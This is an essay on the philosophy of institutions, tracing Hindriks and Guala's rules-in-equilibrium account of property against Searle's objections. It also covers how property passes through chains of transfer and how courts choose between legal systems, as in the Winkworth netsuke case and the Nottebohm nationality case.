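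Two players can agree on heads or tails more easily than on who gets a field, because neither cares which side of the coin they both choose. When each player prefers a different option, each is tempted to hold out for their own, and experimental support for focal points is weaker in these cases. The experiment by Fabbri and colleagues is more directly relevant to property because adults in a laboratory competed for tokens in the hawk-dove game itself.

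The experimenters varied what distinguished the two players. In three versions one player already possessed the tokens, either as an arbitrary gift or as a reward for doing best in a treasure hunt or a laborious task. In two further versions nobody possessed the tokens, and the experimenters gave the players colour labels, either arbitrarily or by merit. In theory a colour can coordinate players as well as possession does, since "blue uses, red abstains" is also an equilibrium, but possession worked better in the experiment, and players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the tokens. In the versions with possession, every group that settled on a rule let the possessor keep the tokens.

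The experiment had no police or courts, but the players had lived all their lives among people who respect possession. The result shows that possession stands out to such people, but not why. The reason might be a part of human nature that we share with other animals, or every player might have learned to respect possession as a child. Either explanation is compatible with Lewis's theory, since a precedent can come from outside the laboratory.

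### Why possession stands out, and to whom

Sugden (2005), in *Possession*, looks for the explanation in the form a rule of property must take. The rule must assign each thing to some person, so it needs a relation between people and things. People tend to choose a relation that already exists and is easy to see. If one claimant is standing in the field with a plough and the other is coming through the gate, the first already has a conspicuous connection with the field. A colour label describes only a person, so people would need a further step to connect it to anything they might own.

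The legal scholar Henry Smith (2014), in *The Elements of Possession*, builds on salience-based accounts of convention. He treats possession as a first approximation of property, a simple way of dividing the world into persons and things and associating each thing with someone. Law then refines it. The game is similarly limited, covering only who may use the land today. Hindriks and Guala call what it describes "property*" to mark it as much simpler than legal property.

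The woman in the earlier example bought or inherited her field and is away from it. Hume had rules that cover such cases. Besides first occupation, he listed long possession, inheritance, ownership of whatever one's property produces, and transfer by consent. Each can serve as a signal in the game if people know it and know that others do too. But a purchase thirty years ago is much harder to see than a man ploughing, so a village that relies on such signals needs witnesses, long memories or a register.

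Sugden's argument depends on the same relation being conspicuous to everyone. Abitbol doubts that this holds across cultures and reviews evidence from psychology. Japanese participants who saw the same animated underwater scenes as Americans made more statements about the background and how things in it were related. When older Americans explained an acquaintance's behaviour, they referred more to character and less to circumstances than Indians did. If people notice different things, different options will come first to their minds, and they should also be worse at guessing what comes first to others' minds (secondary salience). Abitbol predicts that culturally mixed groups will coordinate less well than uniform ones.

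Schelling's questions give this some support. He put the New York question to people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to the city arrived at Grand Central. When Abitbol prepared a version for participants from 45 countries, he replaced the New York question with one about which capital city to meet in. The original would have made little sense to people who did not know New York.

Even people who share a culture and agree that the first possessor should win can disagree about who was first. Hume describes two groups of Greek colonists who heard that a nearby city stood empty and each sent a messenger. When the messengers found that the report was true, they raced to claim the city. The slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought nobody could settle whether throwing the spear counted as taking possession, because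 that depends on how the imagination connects a person with a thing, and the imagination has no exact standard for such a case.

British colonists treated Australia as land without an owner, partly because the people who had lived there for tens of thousands of years did not farm or fence it in ways the colonists recognised as possession. Both peoples could have endorsed a rule of first possession and still drawn the boundary in different places. To predict where a convention will put a boundary, one therefore has to know how the people concerned describe their situation, as well as what each of them stands to gain.

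### Borders and courts

Jurisdiction over territory fits the game well. Guala and Hindriks tell an invented story about two real peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze cattle on opposite sides of a river. The river gradually dries up, leaving only a strip of sand. Any herder can now cross, so the two peoples face the property game over every pasture in the valley. The Nuer keep grazing to the north and the Dinka to the south. With the payoffs given above, and an equal chance that a contested pasture lies on either side, each people averages 1.5.

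Searle's tribe likewise kept respecting the line of stones left by its wall. The river story adds a reason people would do this. The old line is the only place where everyone already expects everyone else to stop, and a herder who crosses it alone ends up in a fight.

The precedent is ambiguous, however. Suppose the river had moved a kilometre north instead of drying up. Until then, "stay on your side of the river" and "stay on your side of this line on the ground" had required the same behaviour, so the herders' history is consistent with both rules. But the two rules would now assign the pasture between the old and new courses to different sides. Whether the border moves depends on which description stands out to the herders, and they may not have thought about it before the river moved.

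States faced such a problem when oil and gas were discovered under the North Sea. Sugden treats it as a version of the property game with many players, each able to do the others considerable harm. A line equidistant from the opposing coasts gives each piece of seabed to the nearest country, a simple and prominent way to link places to states. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf had made this the standard solution where states had not agreed on another. But West Germany's coast curves inwards, so equidistant lines from its neighbours' coasts would have left it with a small share. West Germany had not ratified the convention, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the equidistance rule did not bind it. The states could start from the equidistant line because it was prominent, but West Germany, which lost by it, could still propose other considerations, such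 as the length of its coast.

Courts can also use order of arrival. If two courts decide the same dispute, the parties may receive contradictory orders, and if each leaves it to the other, nobody decides it. Under the first-to-file rule in United States federal courts, the court that received the case first usually goes ahead and the other gives way. Judges created the rule themselves out of respect for one another's work, and it assigns cases much as the villagers assign fields.

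Decrees can also act as signals. McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, argue that law can influence people by making one outcome salient, in addition to any effect of punishment or respect for authority. They tested this in two experiments that held sanctions and legitimacy constant. In the first, which involved a property dispute, a legal rule changed what people did only where they had something to gain from coordinating. Someone who is told that the law favours his opponent expects the opponent to stand firm, and so has a reason to give way.

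This explains part of what a judge's order does, but it assumes that people already look to the judge. The law student's order in the practice trial changes nobody's expectations about the field. Bailiffs, clerks and other judges expect one another to act on the orders of one court and to ignore orders from anyone else. If a statute directs them to that court, they must also expect one another to follow the statute. At some point there must be an expectation that does not rest on a further decree.

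### Members

Membership can serve as a signal in the game. A member of a rowing club and a guest who has come every week for a year both arrive when only one boat is left. If both insist on taking it, they quarrel and nobody rows. If the rule is that the member takes the boat, the member does best to take it and the guest does best to step aside.

Unlike the order of arrival, this signal is invisible to both people. They have to know how the committee voted and expect others to treat that vote as decisive, so the rule about boats depends on another convention about who can admit people to the club. Friends who row together without a committee would more probably go by attendance. The guest would then count as one of the group, and the member who moved abroad would gradually stop counting. The club has both signals. The list on the wall is likely to stand out to the person who hands out the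 boats, while the other rowers may think the guest belongs more than some of the people listed.

For the member abroad, paying the yearly fee is almost the only behaviour that conforms to the convention. The rest of her membership consists in what people would do if she came back and asked for a boat, and in what they expect one another to do. Lewis defines a convention by what happens in almost every instance of a recurrent situation, but for her the situation has not recurred since she left. The members can still be confident about how she would be treated, because they have seen how the club treats others who return and they count her case as the same kind.

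## Can rules that create a status be reduced to rules about behaviour?

One could describe the absent member's position at the rowing club without the word "member": if she asks for a boat, whoever is in charge gives her one, and nobody objects. Hindriks and Guala think that every status can be described this way, and that "owner", "member" and "judge" are names for sets of rules about behaviour. On their view, a constitutive rule of Searle's kind is an ordinary rule about behaviour split into two parts connected by a name. If that is right, a person who knew how everyone in a village would behave in every circumstance would already know who owned what.

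### Why neither rules nor equilibria are enough

Many economists define institutions as rules, but Hindriks and Guala object that some rules make no difference to anybody. In May 2010 ten French ministers proposed to repeal a law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time, and most people had forgotten it. A list of French institutions compiled from the statute book would have included this ban, even though it had no effect on what women wore.

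The 65 mph speed limit is a harder case, because drivers know about it and still drive at up to 75. Fines for the fastest cars keep drivers near that speed, and Hindriks and Guala add that the police have a reason to tolerate everyone below it. The posted limit still gives drivers and police a rough idea of what to expect, but the incentives explain how fast people actually drive.

If institutions were defined as equilibria, without rules, then butterflies that leave a sunlit patch to its first occupant would have an institution. Hindriks and Guala deny that they do. A butterfly can respond only to who got there first. People represent their situation before they act and can make their behaviour depend on any feature they represent, such as a fence, a grave or a signature, so they can invent new equilibria.

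Hindriks and Guala also exclude equilibria that require no coordination. Suppose two hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. If both go after hares, neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But a hunter who is sure of his hare can ignore the other hunter. In their account, an institution is an equilibrium of a game that has more than one. In such an equilibrium, people's choices depend on a shared signal, and they represent their strategies to themselves in symbols. Hindriks and Guala call this "rules in equilibrium".

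They also distinguish rules that describe behaviour from rules that guide it, which matters for anyone who learns by watching. An observer on a bridge might use "Stay under 75" to summarise the traffic below, while a driver might use it to guide her own driving. The observer's summary can be accurate even if no driver has ever thought of the rule, but an institution requires that the drivers have a rule of their own.

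### From two strategies to the word "property"

The reduction starts from two people, P1 and P2, who want the same land and use the order of arrival as their signal. Each has a strategy:

- **s1:** Use the land if P1 occupied it first; do not use it if P2 did.
- **s2:** Use the land if P2 occupied it first; do not use it if P1 did.

Seen from outside, the pair of strategies is a regularity. To P1 and P2 it is an instruction about what to do. Hindriks and Guala summarise both strategies in a single regulative rule, R:

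- **R:** If somebody occupied a plot before anyone else, she alone has the right to use it.

R contains no name for the institution. They introduce "property*", their name for this simplified kind of property, and use it to split R into two sentences:

- **B:** If somebody occupied a plot before anyone else, the plot is her property*.
- **S:** If a plot is somebody's property*, she alone has the right to use it.

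B is the base rule, which gives the conditions for having the status. S is the status rule, which gives the consequences of having it. Together they form a constitutive rule. Searle's "X counts as Y" corresponds to B alone, so Guala and Hindriks think his formula is incomplete. Someone who knew only that first occupation counts as property*, and not what an owner may do, would not know what "property*" means.

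They use two tests from the logician Nuel Belnap to show that the new word adds nothing of substance. First, a good definition must be eliminable, meaning that people can say without the new word whatever they can say with it. "This field is her property*" passes, since one can say instead that she was the first to occupy the field and so has the right to its exclusive use. Second, a good definition must be conservative, meaning that it doesn't let anyone derive a conclusion in the old vocabulary that they could not derive before. The definition passes this test too, because B and S together yield R, which the villagers already had.

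Suppose the villagers add a further status rule, under which anyone with property* owes the chief a tenth of the crop. It now follows that first occupiers owe the chief a tenth, which did not follow from R. The definition fails because it imposes a tax as well as introducing a word.

Hindriks and Guala think people use status words to save effort. Guala and Hindriks note that the institution of driving on the left has no name because a single rule fully describes it, although one could call it "leftism". An owner may dig, plough, harvest and do many other things, so the word "owner" saves people from listing them.

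The split also shows how institutions vary. In medieval Finland squirrel pelts were money, and elsewhere shells were. The base rules differed, but the status rule, that money is a medium of exchange, was the same. A village that gives land to the first-comer and one that gives it to the latecomer also have different base rules, but they can share a status rule. Someone who moved from one to the other would then know what owners may do but misidentify the owners.

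### Where did the right come from?

Searle replied in 2015 that the reduction fails at the step from s1 and s2 to R. The strategies are imperatives about using and not using land, but an owner is not under orders to use her land. She has a right to use it, and the word "right" first appears in R. So R does not summarise the strategies, and Searle accuses Hindriks and Guala of smuggling the right in. He also thinks the reduction cannot be repaired, because regulative rules govern behaviour that already exists, while a constitutive rule adds a further level of facts. No number of regulative rules will produce a constitutive one.

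Searle is correct that a right does not follow from strategies. When a butterfly occupies a sunlit patch, it uses the patch and intruders leave, but we would not conclude that it has a right to the sunlight.

Guala and Hindriks have a version of the argument that avoids the word "right". In their story, the Nuer and the Dinka live on either side of a dried-up river, and the status rule is that if land is the Nuer's property*, "only the Nuer graze it". The split still passes Belnap's tests. But Guala and Hindriks recognise that this doesn't yet capture property, because a pasture can belong to the Nuer while they let the grass grow or rent the land to an oil company. They therefore restate the rule in terms of permission, so that the Nuer may graze the land north of the river and the Dinka may not. Since they regard a permission as the absence of a prohibition, they only have to explain prohibitions,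 which they represent as a cost to the person who breaks a rule.

The added loss changes which equilibria exist. Hume's neighbours can each carry off the other's crops. Suppose that each gets 2 if both refrain and 1 if both steal, and that if only one steals, the thief gets 3 and the victim 0. Each then does better by stealing, whatever the other does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and no shared signal will solve it. Now suppose that anyone who steals from a neighbour who has refrained loses an extra amount, δ.

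| | B refrains | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − δ |
| **A steals** | 3 − δ, 0 | 1, 1 |

If δ is greater than 1, A does better to refrain as long as B refrains. If δ is 3, for example, a lone thief ends up with 0. The game now has two equilibria, in which both refrain or both steal, so the neighbours have a coordination problem that mutual expectations can solve.

The penalty for breaking a rule, δ, can be a fine, a neighbour's anger or a guilty conscience. Guala (2015) gives examples in *The Normativity of Institutions*. For littering in Singapore, δ is three hundred dollars multiplied by the chance of being fined. For a man who clears snow from the pavement to avoid feeling bad, δ is at least the value he puts on an evening in front of the television. Guala thinks penalties help even where nobody is tempted to break the rule, because people misread signals and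 make mistakes, and they are more careful when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

He also lists eight things that "you ought to slow down" might mean, including that you will be fined, that your reputation will suffer, that you would be contradicting yourself, and that God will punish you. He expects several of these to operate in any society, and concludes that a theory of institutions should represent the effect of an "ought" without deciding what an "ought" is.

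This leaves Searle's question open. A bandit camped at the gate also harms anyone who enters the field, and the table of payoffs would be the same for the bandit and the owner. Guilt would distinguish them, since people don't feel guilty about evading a bandit. But people feel guilty about trespassing because they think they have wronged the owner, so explaining the difference by guilt assumes that she has a right.

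One kind of reduction removes status words such as "owner" but keeps "may" and "must". A second kind also removes "may" and "must", leaving only what people do and expect. B and S achieve the first, provided that R contains the right from the beginning. The argument doesn't achieve the second, and its proponents don't claim that it does. In *Understanding institutions*, their response to critics, Hindriks and Guala (2015) ask only that an account of institutions be compatible with different theories of normativity.

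The rule "Nobody may enter land that another person occupied first" has the grammar of a regulative rule, and it regulates walking, which people can do without any rule. Yet if a community accepts it, the first occupier has a claim against everybody else. Searle would probably find this reduction too easy, because he wanted to explain the right itself, but it still counts against his claim that institutions need a special kind of rule.

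### Promises and unequal shares

Searle also objects to the equilibrium account. Leaving aside the police, a driver's only reason for keeping right is that others keep right. If promises worked the same way, a person's only reason for keeping a promise would be that other people keep theirs. Searle thinks this is plainly false. For all he knows, most people break most of their promises, but he would still be obliged to keep his.

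Separating the practice of promising from a particular promise answers much of this. Searle himself agrees with Kant that the practice would cease to exist if everyone always broke their promises. Expectations may be needed to keep the practice going, but a man's reason for keeping a promise on Friday is that he gave his word on Tuesday. The harder case is a man who would suffer in no way, not even from a bad conscience, if he broke his word. In the model, he has no reason to keep it. Searle would say that he has an obligation and doesn't care, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a promise.

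However, an obligation can exist in an institution without anyone having undertaken it. Guala's example is apartheid. Nelson Mandela recalled that at the firm where he worked, black lawyers were expected not to drink tea from the cups that white employees used. A black person who used those cups broke a norm, though black South Africans had never agreed to it and mostly complied because they feared punishment. Guala uses the example against philosophers who derive the force of institutions from a joint commitment. By 2010 Searle had already weakened his own requirement. He required only that people recognise an institution, which they can do while thinking it a bad thing, and he accepted that recognition can consist of individual attitudes plus mutual belief. That is much closer to Lewis's common knowledge than to the "we" of an orchestra.

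Searle also argues that equilibrium is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution. It isn't sufficient because Hume's two rowers are in equilibrium but have created no institution. Hindriks and Guala can accept this, since they also require the participants to represent their strategies as rules. Searle adds that driving on the right is not an institution in the sense that government and property are, because it doesn't create rights as they do. He grants that this difference matters more than whether we use the word "institution". Hindriks and Guala had already objected that such a distinction would also exclude etiquette, which Searle treats as a matter of regulative rules, and they see no good reason to deny that etiquette is an institution.

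Searle argues that equilibrium is not necessary, because people all over the world respect property although its distribution is often massively unjust. He asks what happens when respecting it is no longer to everyone's advantage. This misunderstands equilibrium, which requires only that nobody can gain by departing from it alone. A landless labourer might gain a great deal from a redistribution of land and still gain nothing by walking onto an estate by himself, if the guards, the courts and the other labourers would all treat him as a trespasser. Searle has a stronger objection when he says he has no idea how anyone would establish that several billion people are in equilibrium, since the claim explains little if nobody can check it.

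### Whether the equilibrium belongs in the definition

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson accepts that equilibria help to explain institutions but would keep them out of the definition. *On defining institutions* (Hodgson 2015) argues that a thing should not be defined by what it happens to be doing. If birds were defined as animals that are flying, a bird on a branch would not be a bird. If a firm were defined as an organisation that is producing something, it would stop being a firm whenever its workers went on holiday. Equilibria are outcomes of interaction, and institutions outlast them. The markets of 1929 and 2008 were far from equilibrium but were still markets.

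Hodgson defines institutions as systems of rules that structure social interaction. He follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in requiring that a community use the rules or be ready to use them, so not every decree counts. The French ban on trousers therefore fails his test as well.

His point fits title well, since the woman owns her field on days when nobody goes near it. But it is a weaker objection to s1 and s2 than it might seem, because those strategies are conditional, and a villager can have the strategy of keeping off other people's land even while he is asleep. The remaining dispute is whether following the strategy must also be each person's best choice. Hodgson thinks that people sometimes follow rules from duty rather than for their own benefit, whereas Guala and Hindriks represent the duty as a lower payoff for breaking the rule.

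Robert Sugden, whose own account of possession rests on salience, criticises Hindriks and Guala in *On ‘common-sense ontology’* for counting it as a merit that their theory excludes butterflies. He sees no reason for social scientists to adjust their theories to fit what people intuitively say, since biologists and chemists don't. The difference between holder and challenger settles contests among both animals and people, and he thinks, with Hume, that similar effects probably have similar causes.

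Sugden explains such conventions with only two psychological assumptions. Individuals learn by experience to repeat what has worked in situations that seem similar, and emotions such as fear and distress spread from one individual to another. Any species that can learn in this way can settle on new solutions to new coordination problems, as songbirds perhaps do with their songs. Butterflies, which have one fixed response, are therefore an extreme case, unrepresentative of animals without language.

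Hindriks and Guala concede much of this. They write that they have no prior commitment to common-sense ideas of what an institution is or to human exceptionalism, and that coordination does not require common knowledge or collective intentions. Sugden's simpler explanation seems to be enough for first possession, since a dog can learn to leave another dog's basket alone. It is harder to see how a learner without symbols could respond correctly to a sale, because the field, the hedge and the man ploughing look the same afterwards.

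### Selling the field

Searle complains that nobody has ever lived under the rule that whoever first occupies land owns it. The nearest American case he can find is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave 160 acres to anyone who lived on the land, built a house there and farmed it for five years. Federal law imposed this, and families cheated by applying for several adjacent plots. He thinks the rule of first occupation suits seats on a bus. Hindriks and Guala answer that simple rules of precedence are continuous with sophisticated institutions such as property.

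An important difference between a bus seat and a farm is that people sell farms. Hindriks gives the right of transfer as an example of Searle's deontic powers, and Guala and Hindriks think their method can easily accommodate it. They extend the status rule so that the Nuer may transfer their land as well as graze it, and they say that the base rule, that land north of the river is the Nuer's, "can remain the same".

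Replacing the word "owner" with the conditions for being an owner does not work. Suppose the base rule says that land north of the river belongs to the Nuer, and a Nuer family sells a northern pasture to a Dinka family. The pasture is still north of the river, so under the rule it still belongs to the Nuer and the sale changes nothing. The rule therefore needs a clause about buyers, which must require that the seller owned the pasture, because otherwise anybody could sell it. The rule then relies on the idea of ownership, whose conditions it was supposed to give.

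Written out, the rule is that a person owns a field if she has not passed it on and one of the following is true:

1. She was the first to occupy it.
2. She received it from someone who owned it at the time.

Here "received" means only that the previous holder told her before witnesses that the field was now hers, so the word does not presuppose a further institution.

Although the definition mentions ownership in its conditions, it gives a definite answer in each case. Suppose Ada was the first to occupy a field and passed it to Ben, and Ben passed it to Cleo, who still has it. Cleo is the owner if Ben was the owner when he passed it to her. Ben was the owner then if Ada was the owner when she passed it to him. Ada was, because she occupied it first and had not yet passed it to anyone. So "Cleo owns the field" amounts to saying that Cleo received it from Ben, who had received it from Ada,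 who was the first to occupy it, and that none of them had already passed it to somebody else. The word "owner" can be removed from any finite history in this way, because each step goes back to an earlier event and the steps end at the first occupation.

But the sentence that replaces "owner" gets longer with every sale, while R has an if-clause of fixed length, and no fixed length is enough. Suppose the villagers adopt a rule that traces a field back through at most ten transfers. If the trace must reach the first occupier, then after the eleventh sale nobody owns the field. If ten proper-looking transfers are sufficient, a swindler can defeat the rule by "passing" a field that was never his to an accomplice, provided ten further buyers then pass it on in good faith. The last ten transfers will look just like those in the true owner's line, and only an earlier one would reveal the difference.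 A limit of a hundred transfers would fail in the same way after more sales.

Logicians can get back to a single sentence with a method that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. It defines relations such as "ancestor" without circularity, by referring to everything reachable by repeating a step. The owner is then the person at the end of an unbroken chain of transfers, of any length, that starts from the first occupier. This definition contains no word for ownership, so it passes Belnap's test of eliminability if people already understand "an unbroken chain of any length". Passing the test therefore depends on a notion that s1 and s2 never used. P1 and P2 only had to know which of them came first, whereas a villager who follows the new rule may need to know the field's whole history.

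Most communities avoid this by keeping a record. One of Guala's examples of a rule in equilibrium is that "if the land has been registered in your name, you can use it". This rule is as short as R and does not mention owners. But the register entry takes the place of the word "owner", because it stores the result of all the earlier transfers so that nobody has to retrace them. Where the register is only evidence of title, a clerk can write down the wrong name, and people then need either the chain of transfers or the word "owner" to say that the entry is mistaken.

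The reduction still holds in a weaker form. The rule and the full history of occupations and transfers together determine who owns the field, so ownership is not a further fact about the world. But the reduction no longer supports the claim by Guala and Hindriks that status words are "eliminable at no cost" and serve only economy of thought. The word "property*" only saves a few words when nobody can sell the land, but when people do sell it, a community that had no such word, no register and no idea of an unbroken chain of transfers could not state its own rule.

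This supports only part of Searle's view. The definition has the structure he emphasises, where the Y of one step is the X of the next. But mathematicians use definitions of this form all the time. They can define multiplication as repeated addition, for example, and nobody infers that products belong to a new level of reality. The chain also doesn't explain why anyone ought to respect the person at the end of it.

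Membership and jurisdiction can both depend on earlier decisions of the same kind. If members elect newcomers, a member is either a founder or someone admitted by the votes of enough people who were members at the time, so each admission depends on many earlier ones. A judge has authority because someone with the authority to appoint her did so. In both cases, one flawed early admission or appointment can undermine all the later ones that depend on it.

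### When the rule and the practice come apart

Hindriks has since revised the joint theory on his own. In the earlier version, the rule represents the equilibrium, so a rule that people routinely break represents it badly. If drivers routinely go 75, for example, the true speed limit seems to be 75, and the number on the sign is a mere signal. In his later Rules-and-Equilibria theory, an institution is a regularity of behaviour that a rule governs, and the behaviour can fall short of the rule. A larger gap indicates a weaker institution.

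He measures an institution's strength differently for different problems. Where people only need to coordinate, it is strong to the extent that they expect one another to comply. Where they are tempted to cheat, its strength depends on how much weight they give the rule relative to their other reasons. By this measure, the 65 mph limit is a real but weak rule, and a driver who does 72 is breaking it. The ban on trousers had no strength. Searle's promise-breakers also fit this theory better than the earlier one, since a rule can remain the standard for people who often fail to meet it.

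The revision has led the two authors to disagree about what deters people from breaking a rule. Hindriks thinks that shared expectations can make people comply without any sanction. Guala asks why they would, if breaking the norm has no unpleasant consequence. The answer matters for absent owners, because when an owner will never find out about a trespass, her field is protected only by what people think they owe her.

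A practice can also stop and leave behind the objects that once had the status. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, used such cases to study how ordinary people classify money. For the first of four studies, they recruited 200 people. Participants read a story in which American society collapses and dollar bills fall out of use. The survivors trade with either cigarettes or shells, and later switch to the other. The story separates what an object was made for from what people currently do with it. Dollar bills were made to be money but no longer work as money, while shells were not made for anything but are used in trade. The second study used an invented society with a change of regime, so that familiarity with dollars could not influence the answers.

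In the third study, the researchers separated a community's recognition of something as money from its use in trade. One-cent euro coins are officially money, but people rarely pay with them. In prisons that ban cash, cigarettes can work as a medium of exchange whether or not anyone regards them as money. The researchers also asked participants to name properties of money and rate how important each was.

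Participants reliably classified shells and cigarettes as money only while people in the story were using them as currency. However, many still classified the old bills as money after people had stopped using them. Participants tended either to accept the old bills completely or to reject them completely. They named both physical properties of money, such as a serial number, and social ones, such as being a medium of exchange, and rated the social ones as more important. Overall, they gave more weight to social conditions than to the making of the object.

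The results count against the idea that people think of money mainly as a kind of object. They do not decide between Searle's account and that of Hindriks and Guala, because recognition and use are both social conditions. People may have divided over the old bills because the word "money" is ambiguous. Guala and colleagues connect this division with the way people still classify broken artifacts by what their makers meant them to be. Someone can call a worthless banknote money without expecting to buy anything with it, just as they can call a broken clock a clock without believing that it tells the time.

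How much these judgements reveal about money itself depends on what institutions are based on, which Guala and colleagues leave open. If institutions depend on how people classify things, the judgements help determine what money is. If institutions depend on coordinated behaviour, people can be as wrong about money as they are about their own digestion. A similar test for title could use a deed to a field issued by a state that no longer exists. Many people would still call it a title deed, and they could do so while denying that its holder owns any land.

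## Why does the answer depend on which legal system is asked?

A title deed from a vanished state is useless because no court or registry will act on it. But the laws of two existing states can also give different results for the same events, so that one person owns a thing under one country's law and somebody else owns it under the other's. Anyone who asks who the owner is then has to specify a reference legal system, the body of law that should supply the answer. An English judge had to choose one in 1979, in a dispute over a collection of Japanese carvings.

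### A stolen collection comes home

William Winkworth, a collector living in England, owned many netsuke, which are miniature Japanese sculptures. In the 1970s a thief stole them from his house. They went to Italy, where a collector named Paolo Dal Pozzo D'Annone bought them. D'Annone later sent them to Christie's in London for auction. Winkworth recognised his pieces in the sale catalogue in 1977 and went to court (Nicolazzi, Chechi and Renold, 2014, *Case Japanese Netsuke Collection*).

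English law starts from the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, which means that nobody can pass on what he does not have. The thief had no title, so his buyer acquired none, and neither would anyone who bought from that buyer. But under the Italian Civil Code, a buyer can become the owner of stolen goods at once. According to D'Annone's side, he must be in good faith when he receives the goods, the paperwork must suit a sale of that type, and he must not know that the goods have an unlawful origin. Winkworth did not dispute this summary.

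Neither country's rule is obviously wrong. Rowe (1980), in *Stolen Property in the Conflict of Laws*, observes that an innocent person suffers under either, since the loss must fall on either the original owner or the unsuspecting buyer. The English rule gives owners more security, while the Italian rule gives buyers more. The table shows who owned the carvings at each stage, assuming D'Annone met the Italian conditions.

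| Stage | Under the English rule on sales | Under the Italian rule on sales | Under the law of the place where the carvings were at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Winkworth | Winkworth | Winkworth |
| After the theft | Winkworth | Winkworth | Winkworth |
| After the sale in Italy | Winkworth | D'Annone | D'Annone |
| After the return to London | Winkworth | D'Annone | D'Annone |

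In *Winkworth v. Christie Manson and Woods Ltd. and Another* (1979), Mr Justice Slade used the rule in the last column, which lawyers call the *lex situs* rule. English courts had settled on it in 1860, in *Cammell v Sewell*. A ship carrying timber was wrecked off Norway, and its master sold the cargo to a Norwegian buyer. The master had no power to sell it under English law, but he did under Norwegian law, and the English court accepted the buyer's title even though the timber had since arrived in England.

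Winkworth conceded the general rule but asked for an exception. The thief had stolen the carvings in England from an owner who lived there and never agreed to their leaving, D'Annone had sent them back voluntarily, and the court was English. His lawyers suggested treating the carvings as if they had been in England all along. Slade thought that "a wholly fictional English situs" would cause intolerable uncertainty. In his view, commercial convenience required that the law of the place of sale generally decide. A buyer in Italy can find out what Italian law requires, but he is unlikely to know about an earlier theft that might make another country's law apply.

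That is a coordination argument. If each country's courts applied their own law, D'Annone would have owned the carvings in Italy and lost them when they reached London, and nobody could safely buy anything with an unknown past. Courts need a common way to pick a legal system, and everyone can see where the thing was at the time of the sale. Courts sometimes follow this rule even when they would prefer to apply their own law. In a Scottish case that Rowe describes, a thief took a horse in Ireland and sold it there in open market. The Scottish court accepted the buyer's Irish title, although at least one of the judges preferred the Scottish rule, under which a theft permanently taints the goods.

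Applying the law of the place of sale can also favour the original owner. Nicolazzi and colleagues compare Winkworth's case with a dispute over two Dürer portraits stolen in Germany and later sold in New York. The American court applied the same rule, but New York law does not give a good-faith buyer title to stolen goods, so the buyer lost.

In Winkworth's case the judge, Slade, applied English law throughout, even when he chose Italian law to govern the sale. English law contains rules about sales and also rules about which country's sales rules to use, and together they favoured D'Annone. Strictly, Slade decided only that Italian law applied, and left its content to later evidence. He also left open the possibility that an Italian court would itself have referred the question back to English law. In 2007, in a dispute over an ancient Persian relief, another English judge rejected that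 approach and held that the court should apply the relevant country's ordinary domestic law and ignore its rules about choosing between legal systems.

Roodt and Carey Miller (2013) object that the rule can put legal technique above the facts in stolen art cases. Nicolazzi and colleagues fear that it encourages thieves to sell in countries where buyers get good title. Courts could instead apply the law of the country most closely connected with the case. This would probably have helped Winkworth, but it would also have brought back the uncertainty that Slade wanted to avoid.

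English law has its own exceptions to the maxim about thieves. Until the mid-1990s, anyone who bought in good faith at certain open markets acquired title even to stolen goods. In early 1993 a man brought Sotheby's a Gainsborough and a Reynolds that he had bought at Bermondsey Market in London for £145. Thieves had taken both from Lincoln's Inn, but the market rule gave him good title. Parliament abolished the rule in 1994. An owner still has only six years to sue for stolen goods, counted from the first purchase in good faith, as the judgment in *Kurtha v Marks* explains. The six years never run in favour of the thief.

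### Nationals of one state, two or none

Whether a person belongs to a state depends on that state's own law. The 1954 United Nations convention on statelessness therefore defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under the operation of its law. Facts about the person alone aren't enough to establish this. Suppose a couple from a country that gives nationality only to people born on its territory have a baby in a country that gives it only to the children of its nationals. The baby is a national of neither, although both laws are clear and neither was written to exclude such babies. If the parents had come from the second country and had the baby in the first, it would have both nationalities.

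A later convention, from 1961, requires its member states to give nationality to people who would otherwise be stateless in cases like this. Under guidance from the UN refugee agency, "operation of its law" includes how officials apply the law, so a man may count as stateless if the authorities consistently refuse to treat him as a national, even if the statute appears to include him. Applying the definition therefore means examining each state's practice as well as its rules, one state at a time.

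The case of Friedrich Nottebohm shows what happens when one state relies on its own answer against another. Nottebohm, a German, had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, just over a month after the Second World War began, he applied for the nationality of Liechtenstein, where his brother lived. Its law required three years' residence but allowed exceptions. He offered 25,000 Swiss francs to the commune of Mauren and 12,500 to the state, plus a yearly tax, and took the oath of allegiance eleven days after applying. He then returned to Guatemala. In 1943 he was deported to the United States as an enemy national, and Guatemala later took his property. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf in 1951.

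In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice accepted that every state sets the rules for acquiring its own nationality. It asked whether international law required Guatemala to recognise Nottebohm's naturalisation in Liechtenstein for the purposes of this claim, and did not consider whether the naturalisation was valid under Liechtenstein's law. The judges looked for "a social fact of attachment" and found that his only ties to Liechtenstein were short visits and a brother who lived there. They held by eleven votes to three that Liechtenstein could not bring the claim.

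So Nottebohm could be a national inside Liechtenstein even though Liechtenstein could not protect him against Guatemala. In Hindriks and Guala's terms, the base rule for nationality was the same in both settings, but in the second the status lacked one of its usual consequences.

Judge Klaestad, who dissented, found this split hard to justify. Neither side had asked for it, and he saw no proof that states accepted a custom requiring a real link. He also pointed out that Nottebohm had lost his German nationality by becoming a national of Liechtenstein, and had lived there since 1946. Some of the measures against Nottebohm's property came after he had lived there for three years. Klaestad thought that even if a real link was necessary, Nottebohm had one by then.

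Klaestad's doubts about the custom have persisted. *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'* (2019) argues that a genuine link was never a general requirement of international law and that later tribunals have seldom relied on it. The paper was published by a body that represents the trade in citizenship and residence for investors and has an interest in that conclusion that Klaestad did not share.

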